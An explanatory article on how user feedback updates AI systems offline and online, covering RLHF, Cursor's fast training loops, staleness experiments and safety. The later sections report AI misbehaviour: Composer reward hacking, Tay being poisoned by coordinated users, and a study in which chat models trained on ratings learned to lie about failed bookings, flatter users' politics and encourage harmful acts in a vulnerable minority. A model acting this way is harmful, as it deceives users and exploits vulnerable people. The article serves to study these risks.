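# Offline and online processing of user feedback in AI systems, and the value of keeping all of it for inspection

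## What do "offline" and "online" mean for user feedback?

User feedback is any signal, deliberate or not, that a person gives about an AI system's output. Examples include pressing a thumbs-down button, retyping a clumsy translation, writing in to complain, and keeping code that an assistant produced. Developers use this feedback to find faults and judge whether a product is ready, and also to change how the system behaves.

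An AI system is human-supervised if people judge its outputs and can approve or reverse changes to it. Judging outputs is easier than controlling changes, because a person can approve a change only if the system holds it for approval, and can reverse it only if someone can still find it. Human supervision therefore depends heavily on what happens to feedback after it arrives.

In online processing, feedback changes the running system as it arrives or shortly afterwards, with little or no human review of each change. In offline processing, the developer collects feedback and later uses a batch of it to make an update, which people can examine and test before release. Neither term refers to an internet connection. The update cycle is the time between a person giving feedback and users receiving a system changed by it, which can range from seconds to many months.

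### Explicit and implicit feedback

Microsoft's design guidance for AI products defines explicit feedback as information that a user intentionally provides to improve the system. Examples include star ratings, thumbs up or down, questionnaires and typed corrections. Implicit feedback comes from what people do anyway while using the system. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) gives examples from systems that generate text, where editing the output is a negative signal and copying or sharing it unchanged is a positive one.

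Implicit feedback is plentiful because users give it without extra effort, but someone has to guess what it means. For example, a person might copy an answer to show a colleague how bad it is. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a guidebook chapter for product designers, similarly notes that people may open a recommended item out of curiosity or to dismiss it, and may not want more like it.

Explicit feedback has gaps too. Microsoft warns that users with moderate views may not respond at all. A user normally sees and rates only one answer, so the developer learns nothing about the other answers the system could have given. Ratings can also be very noisy. Kreutzer and colleagues cite translation logs from an e-commerce site in which the user ratings were too unreliable for the system to learn anything from them.

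### How a rating changes a model

To train a model on a thumbs-up, developers must first convert it into a number, called the reward signal. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what the model writes, to increase that number.

The simplest conversion rescales ratings into rewards. In one translation study that Kreutzer and colleagues describe, ratings from 1 to 5 became rewards from 0 to 1, so four stars gave 0.75 and two stars gave 0.25. Training then makes each rated output more probable in proportion to its reward, so even the two-star translation becomes more probable, though by less. One remedy is to subtract the running average reward from each new reward. If rewards so far have averaged 0.6, the four-star translation scores +0.15 and the two-star one −0.35, and training makes the two-star translation less probable.

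Language models can produce far more answers than people can rate, so developers often train against a substitute for human ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure, usually called RLHF, in three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

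The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives an answer about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained model can then score answers no person has seen, which is its main purpose. Much of the confusion about the word "online" starts with this ability.

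### The steps of an update cycle

User feedback changes a system in several steps. A person gives the feedback, the system records it, and a person or program interprets it. The interpretation leads to a change in some part of the system, the developer tests the result, and users receive it. Each step can be immediate or delayed independently of the others, but the terms "online" and "offline" don't distinguish between the steps.

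Systems commonly combine online and offline processing by logging every rating immediately but learning from the ratings only when the developer runs an update. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend this for products that generate text, because some users are hostile or unrepresentative and because a program can easily misinterpret even honest feedback.

Other mixtures are harder to label. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor updates a coding model. In about five hours, Cursor gathers user reactions, computes new weights, runs tests and releases a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights). For users this is online processing, since feedback from the morning can shape the afternoon's model, but the learning still happens in large batches.

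The interpretation step suffers most when feedback is collected and trained on at nearly the same time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF experiment, hired labellers rated a model's outputs continuously while the reward model and the language model trained on the incoming labels. A bug in any one part broke the whole process, and by the time quality checks had identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's work. On two summarisation tasks, however, human judges preferred the resulting model's summaries about 65% of the time to those of a model trained on the same number of labels collected beforehand. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story cheerfully, the two did equally well. The researchers still planned to switch to batches, in which they would collect labels, train the reward model,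 freeze it, train the language model, and start again.

Testing is the easiest step to skip. A rule saved in a system's memory can take effect immediately unless the developer has built in a delay.

Users can seldom see when a system will process their feedback. Google PAIR advises designers to tell people when their feedback will have an effect and on what, and compares possible replies from an app for runners. One reply, "Thanks for your feedback", promises no change. Another says the next recommended run will not include hills, which tells the user both when the feedback will take effect and what it will change. PAIR also cautions that improvements to the underlying model are almost never immediate, because engineers may have to wait for more data or the next version release.

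### Where feedback can end up

Feedback also varies in what it changes, not just in how quickly it takes effect. Updating the model's weights with feedback alters its behaviour for everyone who uses that version, and nobody can tell what changed by reading the weights. If the feedback trains a reward model instead, only the grader changes, and the assistant stays the same until it is next trained against that grader.

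Feedback can also go into structured memory, which stores rules, facts or past corrections outside the weights in a form people can read, edit and delete. The system looks up the relevant entries while it works on an answer. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats external memory and changed weights as the two main ways a language model can adapt lastingly to its users.

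Feedback can also go into a report that a person reads, and no part of the system changes until that person decides something. This is more common than users might suppose. Kreutzer and colleagues observed in 2020 that companies used interaction logs mainly for one-off assessments, such as whether to keep or replace a system. Lambert makes a similar point about chat products that show two answers and ask which is better. The button looks the same in each product, but some developers train future models on the choices, and others only use them to compare the models they have.

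A system can respond to feedback without learning from it. A "show less of this" button may only filter what appears on the screen without changing the model, as Google PAIR points out. A chat assistant that accepts a correction and then gives a better answer is usually just responding to the text of the conversation, and the improvement is lost when the conversation ends. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this kind of exchange, which generally leaves the model's parameters unchanged, from feedback that developers use to update them.

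### One refund correction, three routes

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions. On Monday morning it tells a customer that the shop does not refund opened headphones. The customer replies that the shop does refund them within 30 days. The assistant was right, and the customer is remembering a holiday offer that has ended. The assistant may well back down and apologise, which so far misleads one person.

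The system immediately turns the correction into a rule in shared memory: when a customer asks about opened headphones, offer a refund within 30 days. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a system much like this with simulated bank customers. After each conversation, the agent wrote what it had learned as a when–then rule in a memory service that many agents and users could share. It could not write during the conversation, a precaution against saving its own confident mistakes. Automatic filters rejected malicious and low-value entries, and no person curated the store. But the corrections in that experiment came from the benchmark's answer key and were always right, while the shop's correction comes from a customer who wants a refund and may be wrong.

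So the false rule takes effect within minutes of the conversation ending. From then on, everyone who asks about headphones hears about a refund that does not exist, until somebody notices and deletes the rule. The damage is limited to questions for which the system looks up the rule.

If the shop had kept a private memory for each customer, only the first customer would have met the error again. A shared memory that labels each preference with its user is a compromise, but an agent can still apply one user's preferences to another. In experiments in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents saw which user each stored preference belonged to and were told to treat other people's preferences as weak hints, but some copied them anyway. In one case, the current user's memory specified a milk tea with extra ice, but the agent followed the preference of another user, who had ordered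 the same drink hot.

With **a nightly training batch**, nothing changes on Monday. Overnight, a program has to work out what the message asks for. Real messages often mix several things. The customer might have written that the refund answer was wrong, that a shorter reply would be nice, and that a different parcel is late. Li and colleagues built a method for splitting such messages into parts. A requirement that every valid answer must meet becomes part of the model's default behaviour, a compatible preference stays conditional on the situation, and a separate request, like the one about the parcel, is left out of training. The language model sorts the parts itself by comparing each with the original question. A model that does not know the shop's refund policy would be unlikely to notice that the correction is false.

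One false correction among thousands may barely move the weights. But if fifty customers submit the same false correction because they remember the same holiday offer, their corrections all move the weights in the same direction, and averaging over a large batch does not remove the mistake. Once the new checkpoint is released, every customer who asks can get the wrong answer, and the error may have spread to related questions about exchanges or opened speakers. A test before release would have caught the error only if it included a question of this kind, and afterwards there is no single rule to delete.

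**A person reviews it first.** An employee compares the correction with the shop's policy and rejects it. The error reaches no other customers as long as the employee is careful and the policy document is up to date.

Waiting for review leaves other customers with wrong answers when the customer who gave the feedback is right. If the shop really had changed its policy, with forty people a day asking about opened headphones and a reviewer two days behind, eighty of them would get an answer that the shop already had the means to correct. With the shared memory, almost none of them would. A shop can also combine review with either of the other routes by having an employee check a proposed memory rule or training example before it takes effect. It could reasonably require this for refunds but let a preference for shorter replies through unchecked.

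### Why papers use the words differently

Research papers often use "online" in a different sense. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that the two terms have no unified definition in this field. Kreutzer and colleagues use "offline" much as a product team would, to mean logging user ratings now and updating the system later. In preference training, "online" often means that the model generates new answers during training and these are scored immediately, though not necessarily by a user.

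An experiment at Meta shows how much the meanings can differ. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on 1,000 prompts taken from old ChatGPT conversations. One copy of the model wrote answers, a fixed reward model scored them, and training updated a second copy. In the runs they called online, the researchers refreshed the writing copy after every training step, so the answers always came from the newest weights. In the offline runs, the writing copy never changed. On an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4, the starting model had a win rate of 27.3%. Offline training raised it to 53.2%, refreshing every ten steps to 81.6%, and online training to 83.1%.

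Those large differences are evidence for training on fresh answers, but not for letting customers' corrections change a live product immediately, because no customers took part. A company could train a model online while processing user feedback offline. For example, it could collect ratings for three months, fit a reward model to them, run the online training in its own data centre and then test the result for weeks before release.

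The Meta team varied how far the training data was on-policy, meaning that it came from the same version of the model that the training was updating. By the strict definition, data stops being on-policy after a single update, so Gao and colleagues count answers from the starting model as off-policy for every later version. Lambert notes a looser usage for preference data, in which answers from the current family of models also count as on-policy.

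User logs are nearly always off-policy to some extent, because an older version of the model wrote the answers in them. A standard correction weights each logged answer by the new model's probability of giving it divided by the old model's. If the old model gave an answer 10% of the time and the new one would give it 30% of the time, its rating counts three times as much. The method requires a log of the old probabilities and an old model that varied its answers. As Kreutzer and colleagues explain, commercial systems tend to show only the most likely output, so their logs contain little of this variation.

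Other authors define the terms by where the judgement comes from. Gao and colleagues treat a reward model as part of the environment and therefore call RLHF online. They acknowledge that some researchers call it offline if the reward model stays fixed, arguing that a fixed model cannot keep representing the people it was meant to stand for. Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Probe*, call access to feedback online if the learner can get a score for any answer to a training prompt, whether from a person or from an automatic test of a program. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* uses "online" only for RLHF in which developers can gather more preferences as they go. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes RLHF as online in its ideal form, with a person responding to every answer, and offline in practice because that would cost too much.

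Papers also use "online" for processes that update a model slowly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses "iterated online RLHF" for rounds of collecting new comparisons, mixing them with the old ones and retraining. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), such rounds typically took about a week, and the feedback came from crowdworkers. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes this batch version from a sequential one that updates the model after every comparison, and adopts the batch version because updating a large model is expensive. Readers who see "online" in a paper therefore have to check who supplied the judgements and whether any system in public use changed as a result.

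The technical and everyday meanings do coincide when the scores have to come from real users. The developer can then get scores for a new version's answers only by releasing that version and waiting for people to react, so on-policy training requires quick releases. Cursor reported that for its code-suggestion model, rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

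## How does a fast feedback loop work, and what does it gain?

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has published accounts of two fast feedback loops that use its customers' reactions. One trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and the other trains Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported at the end of November that the editor had become Grok Build, but both accounts use the old name.

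### Tab: when is a suggestion worth showing?

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next action every time they type a character or move the cursor. If the prediction seems good enough, the editor displays it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a 2025 company post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

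Wrong suggestions distract people, and the code on the screen does not always show what the programmer intends, so it is sometimes better for Tab to show nothing. A second model can act as a filter, estimating the chance that the user will accept a suggestion and hiding it if the chance is low. GitHub's rival assistant Copilot seems to have worked this way in 2022. Parth Thakkar examined it and found a scoring formula with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Cursor chose instead to retrain the model that makes the suggestions.

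Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if users have at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set the reward at +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

If an acceptance earns a reward of 0.75 and a rejection earns −0.25, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. A model that maximises reward will show the first and withhold the second. At a 25% chance, the expected reward is zero, because one acceptance offsets three rejections. For a different threshold t, a developer would set the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

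Cursor's actual reward also counts the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more. If size didn't count, a suggestion that closes a bracket would earn the same reward as one that writes a function.

### Why the training data has to be fresh

To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. "Policy" is the technical word for whatever chooses the actions, which here is the Tab model. The model behaves partly at random, so in the same situation it sometimes shows one suggestion, sometimes another and sometimes none. Training makes the actions that earned a high reward more probable and the ones that earned a low reward less probable. In symbols, the direction in which to move the weights θ is

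∇(average reward) = average of [reward × ∇ log P_θ(action)].

P_θ(action) is the probability the model assigns to an action, and ∇ log P_θ(action) is the direction that raises this probability fastest. The average on the right is over actions the model takes with its current weights.

If the model shows a suggestion on 60 of 100 visits to a point in a file and programmers accept it 6 times, the acceptances add 4.5 to the reward and the 54 rejections subtract 13.5. The total is −9, so training makes the model show the suggestion less often.

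After that update, the logged suggestions belong to the previous version of the model. The new version may show the bad suggestion on only 20 visits and replace it with something else, to which the old log contains few or no reactions. Reweighting the log can correct for suggestions that have become more or less common, but it can't supply reactions to suggestions that nobody saw. Jackson and colleagues explain that those reactions come only from another release. Cursor's cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours therefore allows 12 to 16 updates a day on fresh data.

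Such a short cycle also requires a lot of traffic. At 400 million requests a day, Tab receives about 33 million in two hours. A product with 4,000 requests a day would take more than 20 years to receive that many.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model had shown 100 suggestions and users had accepted 30, the new one would show 79 in the same situations, and users would still accept about 30 but reject 49 instead of 70. Tab seems to have improved mainly by dropping unwanted suggestions, as expected from a reward that penalises rejections. However, an acceptance doesn't prove that the code was right, because a programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

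A small version of this loop needs few parts. In RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*, a recipe from an open-source project, an editor extension requests completions from a server and reports whether the user accepted each one. A training service uses these reports to update a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The developers had to modify the extension because the standard version could not send this feedback. The recipe reports no results, and its loop has no test between receiving feedback and changing the weights.

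### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, where the model can run commands and edit files without affecting anyone's real project. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the model is not, and using a second model to play the user introduces errors. In their 2026 post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues say the main attraction of training on real sessions is that it avoids these errors.

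At the start of each five-hour cycle, software in the editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint. Data pipelines gather billions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from these sessions and convert the responses into rewards. Cursor then adjusts all the model's weights and tests the new checkpoint on several sets of tasks, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting data again.

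Cursor keeps this loop fast for the same reason as with Tab. Even with fresh data, the reward is noisy and Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Stale data would make learning harder still and raise the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The cycle can be this short only because users typically react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check back every few hours or less often as coding models take on longer jobs. Reactions will then be rarer but more informative, because users will be judging a finished piece of work each time. Longer jobs will also slow the loop, however quickly Cursor can train and release, because each cycle has to wait for feedback.

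Cursor measured the gain for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users over the same period. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. An edit's survival is better evidence of usefulness than its acceptance, so the 2.28% increase is more important than it looks. The loop also led Composer to exploit gaps in its reward, which is called reward hacking.

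Live feedback seems to refine a model that gets most of its ability elsewhere. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the announcement of a later version, attributes that version's improvement to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

Neither the Tab figures nor the Composer figures show how much the speed of the loop contributed. Tab's new model differed from the old one in both its training method and how often Cursor updated it. The Composer test measured an improvement in the model but didn't compare cycles of different lengths. Neither post describes a test that isolates the effect of speed. To do that, Cursor would have to use the same reward and training method for two groups of users, release a checkpoint to one group every five hours and to the other every week, and compare the two models after a month or two.

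### The same preferences with fresher answers

Researchers have made this kind of comparison outside live products by varying the freshness of the answers and holding most other things constant. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is an early example from Google DeepMind, using models that are small by present standards. It used four public datasets of human preferences, covering summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and general chat. To keep the judgments consistent, the researchers trained a large preference model on the human choices, used it to relabel every pair of answers, and treated its labels as correct from then on.

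The offline runs trained a language model directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, the researchers first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs. The language model then kept writing new pairs of answers, and the preference model picked the better answer in each. Both runs used the same loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Both also started from the same set of judgements, so the online runs had no extra information about what people prefer.

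Training for longer moves a model further from its starting point, so the team compared models that had moved equally far. They measured the distance by the KL divergence, which is the average of

log [P_trained(answer) / P_start(answer)]

over answers that the trained model writes. The value is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the model comes to favour answers that it would rarely have given at the start.

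At equal distances, the online models generally won more of the large judge's comparisons. Their best checkpoints also beat the best offline ones on all four collections, with wider margins for summaries and helpfulness. The researchers tried several training settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, so the comparison if anything favoured the offline side. Both kinds of run got worse when training went on too long.

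To test whether online training works better simply because it covers a wider variety of answers, the team saved every pair that an online run had generated and trained an offline model on all of them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. In random order, the same pairs were generally little better than the original offline data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but performance fell as the shuffling increased. A model apparently learns most from an answer while it still resembles the version that wrote it, and a short delay makes little difference.

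However, the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result on the general chat data, and they roughly matched it when the researchers switched to a simpler loss that only trains the model to imitate the winning answer.

Using higher-quality answers offline did not match the benefit of using fresh ones. The team built an offline dataset from the answers of a finished online model that won most of its comparisons, but the offline model trained on it improved only slightly.

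Part of the reason is that the main loss function depends only on the gap between the winning and losing answers. A model can widen the gap by making both less probable. If the winner falls from 2% to 1% and the loser from 2% to 0.1%, the winner goes from equally likely to ten times as likely, but the probability taken from both has gone to answers that nobody has judged. The offline models wrote worse answers even though they became better at recognising winners, identifying 60–70% of them correctly in the original pairs, while the online models did no better than chance. In online training, an answer that gains probability soon appears in the model's own output, where the preference model can give it a low score.

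### How stale can the answers be?

Most teams would settle for a schedule between refreshing at every step and never refreshing. The Meta experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, which used separate copies of a model for writing and training, tested several such schedules. Besides the chat prompts, it used mathematics problems, for which a program checked each final answer against a reference.

| When the writing copy received new weights | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
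|---|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | too unstable | too unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps caused no measurable loss compared with online training, as the difference was well within the margin of error. Offline training gained 6.3 points, while online training gained 11.3.

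The chat results are less uniform. AlpacaEval, judged here by GPT-4, and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o, both test how well a model follows instructions. On AlpacaEval, refreshing every ten steps kept 95% of online training's advantage over offline training. On Arena-Hard, the same schedule kept only about 40%, and keeping 95% required a refresh every five steps. Refreshing every 100 steps made chat training unstable. The chat prompts filled only 32 steps, so the model would have gone through all of them about three times before the writing copy changed.

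Periodic refreshing can thus preserve most of the gain, though the tolerable delay depends on the task and the measure of success. Refreshing less often also saves time, because the copy of the model that writes answers can produce them for several steps in parallel. The choice of training method can matter more than refreshing even more often. The figures above come from direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group, was also run fully online. It scored 75.2 on AlpacaEval, well below the 81.6 from refreshing every ten steps, but did better on Arena-Hard, with 54.3.

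Training on fresh answers can also make a model better at maximising a flawed reward. The reward model for chat gave higher scores to long answers, and answers grew longer in the online and periodically refreshed runs. The researchers corrected for length when they chose a checkpoint. Online training on chat alone also reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, a loss that would not have been visible from the chat scores alone.

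Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, found that training on new answers helped when the feedback was written comments. Their method trains a model to write an answer that matches a given comment, without converting comments into numbers. Developers can then ask the model for the kind of answer that earns praise. Another model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the comments in place of human users. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after offline training, and to 38.7% after an online stage with new answers and new comments.

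Their fully online version, with one update for each round of fresh answers, reached only 35.3%. Making four updates per round produced the 38.7%, but those rounds also contained four times as many prompts, which may account for some of the difference. Scores were 2.5 points lower with comments in the style of ordinary users than with comments in the style of a professional reviewer. Short answers earned praise for being concise, and training on that praise made the next answers shorter. Learning became unstable until the researchers removed comments about brevity.

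### From training steps to release cycles

These experiments measure staleness in training steps, but a product team plans in hours or weeks. If the team makes one update from each batch of feedback and releases the result before collecting more, its data is on-policy however long the cycle lasts. A longer cycle then means fewer updates, so a team with a weekly cycle makes one update a week instead of the 84 it could make with a two-hour cycle.

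A team with a weekly cycle can try to catch up by making dozens of updates from each week's log, but the later updates rely on increasingly stale answers. The Meta results suggest this might not harm training on mathematics but could ruin training on chat. The numbers don't transfer directly, because a step at Meta used 32 or 64 prompts, while a Composer cycle uses billions of tokens.

Training online against a reward model uses answers from the current language model without needing a release, but the reward model still becomes outdated. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the smaller preference model became less accurate as the language model's answers grew less like those the preference model had trained on. The team would still need new human judgements from time to time, though probably not every two hours. A very fast release cycle is most useful when a reward model predicts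 users' responses poorly, as it may for Tab, where acceptance depends on what the programmer is thinking.

### Learning from deployment in rounds

Slower loops can also produce large gains. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to talk to two chat models with internet search, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. The workers rated every reply. When a reply was bad, they explained the problem, identified whether it came from the search query, the use of the results or the reply itself, and supplied something better.

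Retraining on the ratings alone raised the share of good replies from 33.2% to 37.8% for BlenderBot 2, and from 49.3% to 55.5% for SeeKeR. Adding corrections to individual parts of the system, gathered by asking what had gone wrong, raised it to 47.0% and 59.1% with the same training method.

The researchers then collected conversations with the retrained models and trained SeeKeR again. On unfamiliar tasks, a measure of word overlap with reference replies rose from 20.9 to 21.5. The second round supplied 9,817 training conversations, compared with 5,592 in the first, so the small gain may have come from the amount of feedback rather than how recent it was.

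Old feedback was also useful. BlenderBot 3, a model with 175 billion parameters, was trained partly on corrections that workers had given to models almost 60 times smaller, and 64.8% of its replies were good. A correction can stay useful after the model that prompted it is replaced, because a better search query is still better whichever model wrote the bad one. A developer learns much less about one model's replies from a thumbs-down on another's. But the workers were paid to give this detail, and Xu and colleagues warn that asking ordinary users for it might drive them away.

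*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that learns from transcripts of a deployed model at work, without ratings or corrections. The same model writes down general lessons from the transcripts, and training then moves the lessons into the weights. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, has the lessons in its prompt, while the copy in training, the student, does not. The student writes responses, and training adjusts its probability for each next word towards the teacher's. The developers then deploy the student, collect new transcripts and repeat the process.

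The loop was tested on two small text games, and the models weren't told the rules. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, a model's success rate rose from 7.5% to 18.2% with the lessons in its prompt, and to 21.4% after one round of training them into the weights. Training on the raw transcripts instead of the lessons raised it only to 7.8%. In Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole, a smaller model's success rate rose from 7.3% to 31.1%. Further rounds improved the results in both games.

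The Frozen Lake model reached 31.1% with lessons from its own games but only 22.7% with lessons from a larger model, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it. Training the student on the teacher's responses instead of its own gave lower success rates and weakened its ability to follow instructions outside the game.

In both games, the feedback is always true because the program reports a wall only where there is one, whereas customers' corrections may be wrong.

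## Does processing feedback in batches prevent it from teaching bad behaviour?

The safety argument for batching is that the delay gives people time to discard false corrections and test the new checkpoint. The usual example of what happens without the delay is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter within hours of its release in March 2016.

### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

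Microsoft designed the chatbot Tay to talk like a young American and said it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, recounts that Twitter users quickly found ways to make Tay post offensive messages, and that Microsoft took it offline in less than 16 hours.

Much of what Tay posted required no learning. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that a search through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever the user typed next.

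Some offensive tweets came unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) described Tay as having internalised the trolls' language. But Microsoft had built Tay from public data, and a crude text generator could produce such a sentence without learning it from trolls. Within 15 hours Tay also called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism, which looks more like unstable output than a learned opinion.

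People close to the project described Tay's learning in different ways. One of its developers told BuzzFeed that talking to Tay made it smarter about "how she can speak to you" (quoted in Walker, 2016). That may only mean that Tay adapted to the person it was talking to. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote afterwards that the company had expected the AI to improve through more interaction, and that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. The entry on Tay in *Case Studies Page*, a copy of a catalogue of attacks that Microsoft compiled with the research organisation MITRE, makes the stronger claim that the bot used its Twitter conversations as training data and that users worked together to poison that data.

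Even if the catalogue is right, "training data" could refer to phrases that Tay saved and reused or to examples that changed its weights, and the published accounts do not establish which. Batching would have helped in either case, because someone could have read the tweets before Tay learned from them. It would not have affected the repeat function, which did not depend on how often Tay learned. To stop the tweets that function produced, Microsoft would have had to remove it or check what Tay was about to post. Microsoft did test Tay before releasing it, and Lee's statement describes filters, user studies and stress tests.

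### Training on ratings in rounds

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that gives better evidence about batching. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Before the experiment, the model had already been through safety training and behaved well in almost all of the test situations.

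In each round, the current model held new conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Most runs sampled 160 conversations per situation, giving ten of each. The researchers trained the model on both sets, then began another round with the updated version. The training method, KTO, learns from single rated answers, which suits a thumbs-up button because users don't have to compare two answers.

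This is offline processing, and the researchers could have stopped after any round to read the conversations.

The researchers tried four kinds of task:

- In the therapy conversations, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or an urge to steal, and gave high ratings to replies that supported what they wanted to do. The model learned to encourage them. It told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that taking medicine from work to sell was only borrowing against future winnings.
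- In the booking conversations, the model tried to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant or an event, and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure but gave poor ratings if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of it, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened.
- In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers set up the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
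- In the political conversations, the model learned to guess the user's views from the question and agree strongly, however extreme they were.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew worse as training continued. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

### How 2% of users can change a model

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Real people with a gambling problem would often prefer honest advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy task with two kinds of user. Most gave high ratings for sound advice, and a minority did so for encouragement. Each conversation came with a profile of the user, like the notes a chat product might keep in its memory. The minority's profiles implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

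Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

It might seem that the other 98% should have outvoted them. But the model can tell the groups apart and give each a different answer, so the majority's ratings never count against what it tells the minority. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while the others rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. The average ratings are then

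- sound advice for everyone: 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.94
- encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14
- encouragement for vulnerable users only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

The third option scores highest as long as there are any vulnerable users, and a larger batch only makes this small advantage easier to detect in training. Training on the most extreme ratings can also give a minority of users outsized influence. If a developer keeps the top-rated 6.25% of conversations, and vulnerable users give the highest ratings, 2% of users could supply nearly a third of the positive examples.

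Removing words like "gullible" from the profiles would not solve the problem. In further runs, half the users were vulnerable, and the researchers varied the clues that identified them. In one version, the only clue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the vulnerable users even faster than when their profiles described them as gullible, perhaps because that word had made it more cautious.

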